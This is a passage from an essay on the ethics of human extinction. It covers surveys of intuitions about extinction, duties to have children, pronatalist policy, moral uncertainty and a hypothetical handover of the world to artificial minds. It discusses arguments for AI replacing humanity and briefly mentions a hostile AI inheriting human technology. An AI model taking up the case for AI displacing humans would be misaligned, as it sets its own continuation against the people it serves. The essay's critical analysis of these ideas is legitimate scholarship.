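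Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread, regardless of whether they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet work to speed it up. Kulveit thinks this creates an uncomfortable tension, and that a story about giving birth to worthy heirs would relieve it by making the builders heroes. One commenter objects that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit agrees that it would have been better to use several ideologies as examples.

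Even if Kulveit is right about the psychology, Faggella's argument could still be sound, just as people who fear death can be right about an afterlife. Kulveit's more useful criticism is that successionists sometimes defend the modest claim that some future handover might be desirable, then treat it as support for whatever handover is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. The possibility that a wiser humanity might one day choose its successors carefully is no reason to welcome the first machines able to replace it.

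## Comparing the theories with what people say in surveys

Writers on extinction often make claims about what most people think. Kulveit says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and Broome thinks that most people are neutral about creating happy lives. Researchers can test these claims with surveys, though the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Parfit's comparison with different victims and futures

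Schubert and colleagues put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

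Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a future without war, crime or sadness if humanity survived. The researchers also surveyed 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism and existential-risk groups, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

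| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In Parfit's version, a nuclear war kills 99% of people. Schubert and colleagues changed this to 80% to make recovery more plausible. In a world of eight billion, going from that catastrophe to extinction means 1.6 billion more deaths, compared with 80 million in Parfit's version, so this second step should look worse than it did in his version even to someone who counts only deaths. Most people still thought the first step, from no catastrophe to 80% dead, was bigger.

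The version without children comes closest to fading. It roughly doubled the British share, but the American rise was small enough to be due to chance, and in both countries more than half still chose the first step. But it describes a sudden disaster that leaves billions of people unable to have children they may want. This is much closer to *The Children of Men* than to Vinding's childless world, and no version described people freely choosing not to have children.

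The version describing a very good future had the largest effect, which Schubert and colleagues attribute to how good that future would be. But unlike the reminder version, it also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some people may have been responding to that loss rather than to the happiness of future people.

The shares also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, as 17% of the British participants who saw the original version did. Those left out would include any pro-extinctionist who thinks an empty world is better than one with survivors.

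### How many happy people make up for the unhappy ones

Most people seem to think that suffering counts for more than happiness. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with American participants. In the first, people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love while the rest always feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants said about 76% would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists. A second group, who answered the same question about the moments of a single life, gave almost the same figure.

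Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a later experiment described mild experiences and stated that the good and bad ones were equally strong. The average fell to 62%. The most common answer was 51%, the classical utilitarian answer, so participants disagreed in a way the average doesn't show.

In the surveys Mogensen cites, 83.6% of people worldwide call themselves happy. If happy people are about as happy as unhappy people are unhappy, humanity passes both tests.

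Researchers asked people what ratio of happy to unhappy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. The average answer was about 100 to one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The organisation infers that people might also want a very high ratio before humans settle other planets. But someone can refuse to push the button while thinking the resulting world would be good, and Caviola and colleagues found that questions about acting produced higher ratios than questions about value.

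### Miserable people who raise the average

Another of these experiments tested the average view where philosophers find it least believable. In one case, 245 participants compared two civilisations whose members' lives were rated from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100. The first had 1,000 people at −100. The second had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. Adding the second group raises the average from −100 to −95 but lowers the total from −100,000 to −190,000.

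Participants tended to prefer the larger civilisation. Caviola and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (full agreement with the average view) to 7 (full agreement with the total view). The mean was 3.3 among people told to follow their gut reaction and 3.65 among those told to think hard. When the extra people were at −10, the means were even closer to the average view, at 2.27 and 2.46.

The same participants then rated, in the abstract, how good or bad it is for new people with lives not worth living to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. The mean was 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), so on average they leaned towards bad. About 35% sided with the total view here after siding with the average view in the concrete cases.

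The way the question was posed may explain part of this conflict. Participants had to say which of two civilisations would be better if only one could exist, and they could not answer that neither should exist. Someone choosing between two hellish civilisations might pick the one where some inhabitants are slightly less badly off, without thinking of those inhabitants as extra people added to a population.

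People may also use the average because they can see it without calculating. In another experiment, most participants preferred a civilisation of 4,000 people at +60 to one of 6,000 at +40. Both have a total of 240,000, but only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. But arithmetic errors can't fully explain the preference, because participants who did all the sums correctly shared it.

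People don't follow the average view consistently either. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 equally happy ones, though the average view ranks the two equally. Yet they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though both civilisations were described as having several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. This fits Frick's view, that humanity should survive but needn't be as large as possible, much better than it fits the total view. At 1.4 children per woman, today's population would take more than six centuries to fall that far.

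For a civilisation of unhappy people, the median ideal size was 100, though one might have expected zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some participants may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake. Others may have assumed that a civilisation must have someone in it.

### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The first question mentioned no other issues, which made it easier to agree.

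The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be about 30% for extinction to deserve the highest priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median answers were 15% and about 40%.

Two experiments tested ways to change these priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median chance of human extinction that they thought would justify making it a top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they compared extinction with issues like healthcare and education, they gave it no more priority than the other half did. In the second experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities either.

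The untrained groups in these experiments differed from each other far more than the training changed answers. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), the first group scored 0.54 and the second −0.68. The groups were asked different questions beforehand, which may have affected their scores, and it would be unwise to treat either number as the public's settled view.

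These results are weak evidence about fading, because most participants in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. Their reasons for thinking extinction bad are more informative. Those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The loss of progress would also apply to a painless ending, and on average participants still thought extinction bad if nobody suffered. So most people don't seem to hold an equivalence view, on which only the process of going extinct matters. They can still think that billions of deaths are worse than the further loss from extinction itself.

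### Antinatalists, successors and philosophers

Fewer than one in ten people in these samples said it would be good if humanity went extinct within a century. This figure doesn't measure how many of them are antinatalists, because someone might welcome extinction for the sake of animals and see nothing wrong with having children. Benatar, who thinks procreation is wrong, might also hesitate to welcome an end within a century because of what the last people would suffer.

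The wording also leaves open whether anything takes our place. It defines extinction as a state in which "no human being will ever live anymore". Someone who would be delighted by a worthy successor and someone who would be appalled by one could both answer "bad" because they imagined an empty planet.

Faggella expects the public to reject his view. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when Carson told the "Worthy Successor" symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". His guess is plausible, but none of the surveys above tested it. A single question about "replacement by AI" would probably measure mostly how frightening people find the phrase, so a survey testing his guess would have to specify whether the successors were conscious, whether people had freely agreed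 to be replaced, and whether humans could share the world with them.

Philosophers have also been surveyed. A survey that Torres announced on Daily Nous had roughly 50 questions and was open to students and professors. The announcement doesn't include results, but the comments on it show how hard the results would be to interpret. One philosopher answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many questions, perhaps most, because they required predictions nobody could make. Another reader objected to a statement that "bad decisions and incompetent actions" would probably cause extinction, since someone who favours extinction might call the same decisions wise. Answers in the middle could reflect ignorance about the future as easily as a belief that extinction is neutral.

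### Whether people share the intuition of neutrality

Surveys are most useful when a theory relies on a claim about what people find intuitive. Broome thinks that neutrality is widely shared, and Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, also says that many people seem to hold some version of it.

Caviola and colleagues found little sign of this. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of one million people at level 0 and judge the addition of one person at +100 or −100. On a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better), adding the happy person scored 5.06 and adding the unhappy person 3.08. The two scores are about equally far from the midpoint, so participants didn't accept the procreation asymmetry either.

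In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) described to participants a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues' summary, nearly 75% thought that a child's happiness and suffering would both be relevant to the decision. Just 15% thought that only suffering was relevant.

A commenter in *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum discussion of the experiments, raises the worry that people were thinking about parents, friends and society instead of the new person. But a second experiment, with 369 people, included a world that was empty before the new person arrived, so nobody else could benefit. The happy person scored 5.64 there, higher than in the first experiment.

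A more serious problem is that the added life was the happiest imaginable. Pettersson describes neutrality as applying to a range of welfare levels, and a life at +100 could lie above that range. However, when asked about new people whose lives were worth living but less happy than the average, participants still leaned towards calling their existence good (mean 4.85).

The midpoint of the scale is also a problem because it meant "equally good". As the example of Ada and Ben showed, a defender of neutrality should say that adding a happy person is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. In the second experiment, people could answer that they didn't know or that the question made no sense, and fewer than 2% did. But someone can think two outcomes are on a par without thinking the question makes no sense.

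None of this affects neutrality about duty. The evidence about outcomes is also limited, because it comes from online surveys of Americans. In his summary of two expert evaluations, David Reinstein called the research a strong start that needed follow-up. For now, philosophers shouldn't present neutrality about outcomes as what ordinary people believe.

That would not make neutrality false. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* reasonably treats public intuitions as a counterbalance that may lead philosophers to re-examine an argument. Doing so could also show that the public is wrong. However many people favour adding lives at −90 in a concrete case but object to it in the abstract, they can't be right both times.

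Making people's answers consistent wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) had 600 people choose principles about population and then judge cases that could conflict with them. The title of another version, *Concrete Over Abstract*, suggests that people tended to keep their judgments about cases over their principles. If the participants who favoured the larger miserable civilisation did the same, they would drop the sensible principle and keep the verdict that it is better to add a thousand people in near-constant agony. Broome did the opposite when he gave up the intuition of neutrality, and the strength of his argument doesn't depend on how many people share that intuition.

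## Moving from values to a decision

Even if everyone agreed that human extinction would be a terrible loss, it wouldn't follow that any particular woman must have a child. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, states the assumption that would connect the two claims, which is that the choice leading to the better outcome is always obligatory. On this assumption, an antinatalist who thinks extinction better must also think that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, and someone who thinks survival better must think the reverse. Roberts accepts the assumption only for the moment, and most people reject it in Boonin's example, where they think giving a small sum to save a distant child is better but not obligatory.

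### Individual and collective duties

In a world of eight billion people, a couple who have a third child make almost no difference to when humanity goes extinct. If only twenty women could still have children, each birth might matter enormously, but those women would have to bear child after child. So if a duty to have children depends on the difference one person makes, it grows stronger as fewer people are left to share the burden.

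A group can have a duty that doesn't fall on any particular member. A village on a flood plain must find people to run the pumps, but no particular villager has to volunteer if enough others do. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) notes that Jan Narveson, who thought creating happy people was morally neutral, allowed that there might be a duty to procreate if the population would otherwise suffer. In a master's thesis, Plackovic (2022) derives a duty to have children from collective duties to meet people's basic needs. Both arguments rest on the needs of people who will exist anyway, such as the old who will need carers. The children would also grow old and need care, so each generation would have the same duty until someone found another way to provide that care.

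Justice between generations doesn't obviously help. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, Anca Gheaus notes that it is hard to see how ensuring human survival could be a duty of justice if, as in Shiller's coal example, our choices change who is born and so wrong no individual. One could instead start from what parents owe their children, and expect each generation to pass on a decent world. But people without children can't fail in these parental duties, so, as *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* points out, such a chain can't prevent extinction when the existence of future parents and children is itself in question.

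In *Why Have Children?* (2012), the Canadian philosopher Christine Overall argues that because of overpopulation, adults in rich countries have a moral responsibility to have no more than one child each. National policy matters, she says, but "Societies do not have fewer babies; individuals do." She rejects a duty to have no children at all, because it would demand a huge sacrifice from people who want them. The same reasoning counts against a duty to have children for people who don't want them. Overall herself thinks people who choose to have none do nothing wrong.

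She accepts that her limit would eventually shrink the population, since some people would have fewer children than the limit allows. But she can imagine larger families becoming justifiable once the population has settled at a level the planet can support. People could therefore have a responsibility to have fewer children now without being obliged to let the species fade away.

### Support, persuasion and pressure

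A government that worries about low fertility can help people have the children they want, try to make them want more, or penalise them for having too few. Reproductive freedom, the freedom to decide whether and when to have children, allows a great deal of help but very little penalty. Governments have broadly accepted this in principle since a 1994 conference in Cairo. According to *Korea's low birth rate issue and policy directions*, the conference treated reproductive rights as basic human rights instead of trying to regulate population size.

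South Korea has tried many incentives to raise its birth rate. Lee (2024), in *Towards an ethics of pronatalism in South Korea (and beyond)*, reports that the country spent $270 billion in 16 years, and that its ideas have included cash rewards, exemption from military service and state-sponsored dating events. The fertility rate still fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly to 0.75 in 2024, according to *Infertility perceptions and associated factors among Korean undergraduate students*. The spending didn't restore the fertility rate, though the rate might have fallen further without it.

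Lee objects to policies that treat low fertility as a problem with people's attitudes, but not, in principle, to child allowances or parental leave. South Korean women face the widest gender pay gap in the OECD, at 31%, and can expect to do most of the housework. A dating event does nothing about what many of them would give up by having children. Even a good policy such as parental leave may make some fathers want fewer children, because they discover how hard childcare is.

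Lee also argues that incentives treat people as means of producing workers, and that a liberal state should present family life as one path among many. The objection seems too strong to apply to every incentive. A tax deduction for charitable gifts, for example, doesn't insult people who don't give. A useful test is whether a policy would be worth having even if it produced no extra births. Affordable childcare and safer maternity wards pass easily, but a dating event is harder to defend if nobody enjoys it.

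Persuasion is acceptable when it consists of honest information, such as how fertility declines with age. It is more troubling when a government asks people to have children for the sake of the nation or the species. *Virtuous procreation and ethical pronatalism* holds that procreation should be voluntary, responsible and respectful, and that patriotism may be an inappropriate motive for it. A child who learned that her parents had her to raise the birth rate would have some reason to feel used.

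The psychologist Michael Ashton objected to Overall that appeals to duty may also affect later generations. If socially responsible people respond to an appeal by having fewer children, and pass on some of their sense of responsibility, each generation will contain fewer people who respond. An appeal to have more children would have the opposite effect, and each generation would contain slightly more people who respond. Ashton thinks the process might be slow, and nobody has tested it.

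Few ethicists defend forcing anyone to have children, but Räsänen and Smajdor (2025), in *Why not coercive pronatalism?*, think that rejecting it requires an argument. South Korea, Finland and Switzerland conscript citizens, and ethicists rarely object. Someone who accepts that the state may force people to risk their lives for the community must explain why it may not force them to have children. In a reply to critics, Lee grants that states may generally act to protect long-term stability, but calls childbirth a special case because the risks would fall on the people who carry and care for the children.

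Both conscription and forced pregnancy impose risks on one group, but forced pregnancy also takes over the inside of a person's body for months and usually makes her a parent for life. The reasons for them differ too, because an army protects people whom an invader would kill or subjugate, whereas a slow fading kills nobody. The comparison would be much closer if existing people would starve without new workers, though even then a society would have to try machines, later retirement and rationing first.

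### Whether a generation may let the species end

The simplest case for permitting a voluntary end builds on these individual freedoms. If each person may decline to have children without anyone else's permission, it is hard to see how eight billion such choices could add up to a wrong. Nobody in Vinding's childless world has used force or broken a promise. A critic could answer that harmless acts sometimes add up to harm. One person who walks across a lawn does no damage, but ten thousand people kill the grass. But the lawn's owner loses something, and it is unclear who would be in that position after everybody has died.

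The case against accepting extinction begins with its irreversibility. If this generation has children, a later one can still choose to stop, but nobody could undo this generation's decision to stop. That decision would settle the question for everyone based on one century's beliefs. People in 1700 were confident in their views on slavery and the status of women, and their answer to whether history should continue would have been based on serious mistakes.

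Creating people is irreversible too, because a child who lives in agony has suffered whatever her descendants decide. Unless Beard and Kaczmarek are right that possible people can have a claim to exist, a generation that stops having children takes no choice away from anyone who was entitled to it. In that case, irreversibility matters because the decision to stop could be wrong, which gives people a reason to be cautious but not a duty to have children. The argument is strongest against acts that end the species when people want it to continue, such as releasing a virus that makes everybody infertile.

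### Following one theory or weighing several

Nobody can be certain which theory of population ethics is true. One response is to follow the most credible theory. Another is to multiply the value each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, then add up the results.

In the example with 100 people at welfare 6, survival adds 50 people at welfare 4. This makes survival better than extinction by 200 on the total view, but worse by 50 on the critical-level view with a level of 5. Suppose someone takes only these two theories seriously, and a point of welfare is worth the same on both.

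| Confidence in the critical-level view | Most credible theory favours | Weighted value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Survival | 125 |
| 60% | Extinction | 50 |
| 90% | Extinction | −25 |

At 60% confidence in the critical-level view, the two methods disagree because the total view is less credible but more is at stake if it is true. Weighing the theories gives the same result as accepting a critical level equal to 5 times that confidence. The level is then 3, so each of the 50 people adds 1 point.

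Following the most credible theory means ignoring all the others, even if one of them is almost as credible. The result also depends on how one divides up the theories. Someone might be 40% confident in the total view and 60% confident in a positive critical level, with that 60% split into 20% each for levels of 3, 4 and 5. The total view is then the most credible single theory, even though that person thinks it is probably false.

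Mogensen argues that weighing theories tends to make people more pessimistic about survival. Inequality is bad in itself on some plausible theories and neutral on others, but he knows of none on which it is good. So anyone who weighs them will count inequality as somewhat bad. Likewise, among theories that judge an added life without looking at anyone else's welfare, the plausible critical levels, above which adding a life makes things better, are zero or positive. But at least one asymmetry favors survival. Frick thinks humanity has final value and others deny it, while hardly anyone thinks the existence of humanity is bad apart from what people suffer or do. So anyone who weighs these views will count humanity as having some final value.

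### Comparing stakes across theories

Weighing different views against each other requires a common scale, and often there isn't one. Suppose we could add a person at welfare 4 to a population whose average is 3. On a critical-level view with a level of 5, this makes things worse by 1. On the average view it makes things better, and if there are already 99 people, the average rises by 0.01. Someone could decide that a rise of 0.01 in the average matters as much as one point on the critical-level view, so that the two cancel. But in a population of ten billion, the new person raises the average by only a ten-billionth of a point, and on the same scale the critical-level loss is a hundred million times as large as the gain in the average.

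Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that this happens for any exchange rate that doesn't depend on population size. In large populations, a person who weighs the two theories will therefore act almost as if the average view were false, even if she thinks it is probably true.

A similar problem arises whenever one theory involves enormous numbers. Suppose someone is 99% confident in theories on which extinction is better by 1,000 units, and 1% confident in a theory on which survival is better by a million. Weighting each theory by her confidence in it gives 990 for extinction and 10,000 for survival, so she would choose survival because of a theory she almost completely rejects. If she then gives 1% confidence to another theory, on which survival is worse by two million because of the suffering it involves, she would choose extinction instead. It seems wrong for the fate of a species to depend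 on which improbable theory has the largest number.

William MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to compare theories that have no common scale. As Mogensen explains it, they rescale the theories so that the values each gives to the available options are equally spread out. If there are only two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size under every theory that ranks one above the other, so the method selects the option favoured by the theories with more total confidence. Under this method, someone who is 40% confident in a theory that favours survival, and 30% confident in each of two theories that favour extinction, should choose extinction by 60 to 40, even though the theory they find most credible favours survival.

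This prevents large numbers from dominating the decision, but it overcorrects by giving a theory on which the choice is trivial as much weight as one on which it would be a catastrophe. A theory that leaves the options unranked, as greedy neutrality may, remains hard to use in any method that needs numbers. None of these methods seems good enough to rely on alone. If they all favour the same option, the uncertainty matters much less.

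### Aversion to risk

Suppose the future has a 0.6 chance of being worth +100 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −120, while stopping now is worth 0. Going on has an expected value of 60 − 48 = 12, so it is better than stopping. But some people would refuse the gamble, as they might refuse to stake their house on a slightly favourable bet.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which such caution can be rational. We start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance, the value of going on is

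−120 + 0.6² × 220 = −40.8

Stopping is now better, and it would still be better with much milder caution. If we raise the chance to the power of 1.2 instead of 2, going on is slightly worse than stopping.

Buchak also thinks that when our choices mainly affect future people, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, because we don't know how much risk they would accept. Richard Pettigrew uses a version of this principle to argue that people who care only about how good outcomes are should prefer extinction. In his model, a long and miserable future has a one in ten million chance, and a long and happy one is a hundred times as likely. Extinction still comes out better if we raise the chances to any power above about 1.38.

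Buchak's principle is supposed to respect the attitudes of the people affected. Mogensen objects that someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she is absent, so we can't work out what the gamble is worth from her point of view. He also argues that extinction isn't a safe option, because wild animals would go on living, well or badly, and another species or a hostile artificial intelligence might inherit our technology.

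Mogensen also points out that nobody knows how much welfare there is in the rest of the universe, and that this uncertainty changes what cautious people should choose. If we square the chances, a certain gain of 2 is better than an even chance of gaining 1 or 4, which is worth 1.75. But if total welfare elsewhere might be 0, 5 or 10, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, the total is worth 5.57 with the gamble and 5.40 with the certain gain. When he adds a similar uncertainty about alien life to Pettigrew's model, survival is better even if we raise the chances to the power of 21. This answers Pettigrew using his own model, although it is very odd that a cautious person must think about aliens before deciding whether humanity should continue.

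### Keeping the choice open

In the gamble valued at 12, people who go on are stuck with the result. Suppose instead that they can find out whether the future will be good or bad, and stop with a loss of 10 if it is bad. Going on is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. It also becomes attractive to a cautious person who squares the chance of a good future, and so values going on at −10 + 0.36 × 110 = 29.6.

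The improvement depends on later people actually stopping. The table shows what happens if they might not.

| Chance that people would stop a bad future | Expected value of going on | Value with squared chances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 29.6 |
| 50% | 34 | −10 |
| 25% | 23 | −26.5 |
| 0% | 12 | −40.8 |

Someone who maximizes expected value should continue in every row. The cautious person should continue only if the chance of stopping is at least about 64%.

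There are good reasons to doubt that it would be so high. A future could be bad because animals or artificial minds suffer, while the people with the power to end it enjoy themselves. A tyrant could prevent people from ending it. Ending a species through childlessness also requires almost everyone to take part, since a few thousand dissenters could continue it. On the other hand, later people may be able to repair a bad future instead of ending it. If they could always turn it into one worth 50, going on would be worth 80.

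They might also learn more about ethics. Nick Bostrom argues that, because we are so uncertain about the moral importance of the far future, we have prudential reasons to keep humanity alive. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* objects that devoting our lives to people we will never meet would be absurdly demanding. This objection is fair against devoting everything to survival, but keeping a choice open may demand much less.

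### A slow fall in births

Suppose world fertility settles at 1.4 children per woman, a rate at which extinction would take more than a thousand years. A government deciding whether to intervene first needs to know why people have so few children. If they want two but can't afford a home, helping them is worthwhile even if the species is in no danger. If they prefer small families, help will change little, and a government that still wants more births will have to rely on persuasion. If only compulsion could raise the rate, the government would have to weigh the loss of the species against forced births, and the case for intervening would be very weak.

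The next question is whether anyone is being wronged. People who decline to have children wrong nobody, but a government wrongs the old if it leaves them without care. Severe shortages of care would justify spending more on nurses and machines long before they could justify pressuring women to have children.

The theories differ mainly on urgency. Someone confident in the total view should favour generous support for parents now, because every smaller generation means fewer happy lives, while someone who leans towards Frick's view or the procreation asymmetry can wait.

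How long people can wait depends on whether the population decline is reversible. If fertility rose to 2.8 after two centuries, with about 540 million people left, each generation would be a third larger than the last, and the population would return to eight billion in about 280 years. So a low birth rate today rules out very few futures. That would change if low fertility became hard to escape, perhaps because schools and maternity wards had closed and few people had ever looked after a baby. The last good opportunity to recover might then come centuries before the last birth.

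People in a shrinking world may also invest less in keeping that opportunity. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use an economic model to show that a greater risk of extinction makes people less patient, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. In the version of the model that adds up everyone's welfare, a falling population has a similar effect because fewer people are left to benefit. At 1.4 children per woman, a project whose benefits arrive in a century would help only about a quarter as many people as it would if they arrived today.

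On most combinations of answers, a society should support parents, provide for the old, and preserve the skills and institutions that a recovery would need, but it has no good reason to pressure anyone to have children. If people in the year 2600 still don't want children, they will have to decide whether to let the species end, and they will know much more than we do about what they would be ending.

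### A planned handover to artificial minds

Suppose that governments plan to hand the world over to artificial minds within twenty years, and that humans would then die out peacefully. Consent comes first, so if many people refuse, the plan should stop, however happy the new minds would be.

If everyone agrees, the value of the handover depends on whether the minds would flourish, suffer or feel nothing. If continued human life counts as 0 and the handover again has a 60% chance of being better by 100 and a 40% chance of being worse by 120, an immediate handover has an expected value of 12. But humans probably couldn't reverse it once the machines control the economy and the weapons, so the 56 from the earlier example isn't available.

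People could first study whether machines suffer. If the study lowered the value of either outcome by 10 and was always right, they would go ahead with the handover only in the good case, and the plan would be worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50. If the study was right 80% of the time in either case, waiting would still be worth 28.4. If it provided no information, waiting would reduce the value of the handover from 12 to 2. The case for delay therefore depends on consciousness research making real progress.

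A small trial would be harder to undo than it sounds, because if the first thousand minds turned out to be conscious, shutting them down might be killing them. A trial keeps the choice open only if people can stop making new minds and still treat the existing ones decently.

The choice of moral theory matters less here than one might expect. On the total view, a vast machine civilisation could be worth so much that even slight confidence in this view outweighs everything else. But if that civilisation would last a billion years, delaying it by a century would lose only a ten-millionth of its future, so a total utilitarian should also want to wait, unless waiting risks losing the chance altogether. If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is almost 10%, and an earlier handover could be worth making if its odds were good enough. A cautious person would need better odds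 than a total utilitarian, since the immediate handover is worth −40.8 when the chances are squared to reflect caution. Someone who follows Frick or Cohen might refuse even excellent odds, because the machines wouldn't be the species he wanted to keep, however well they lived.
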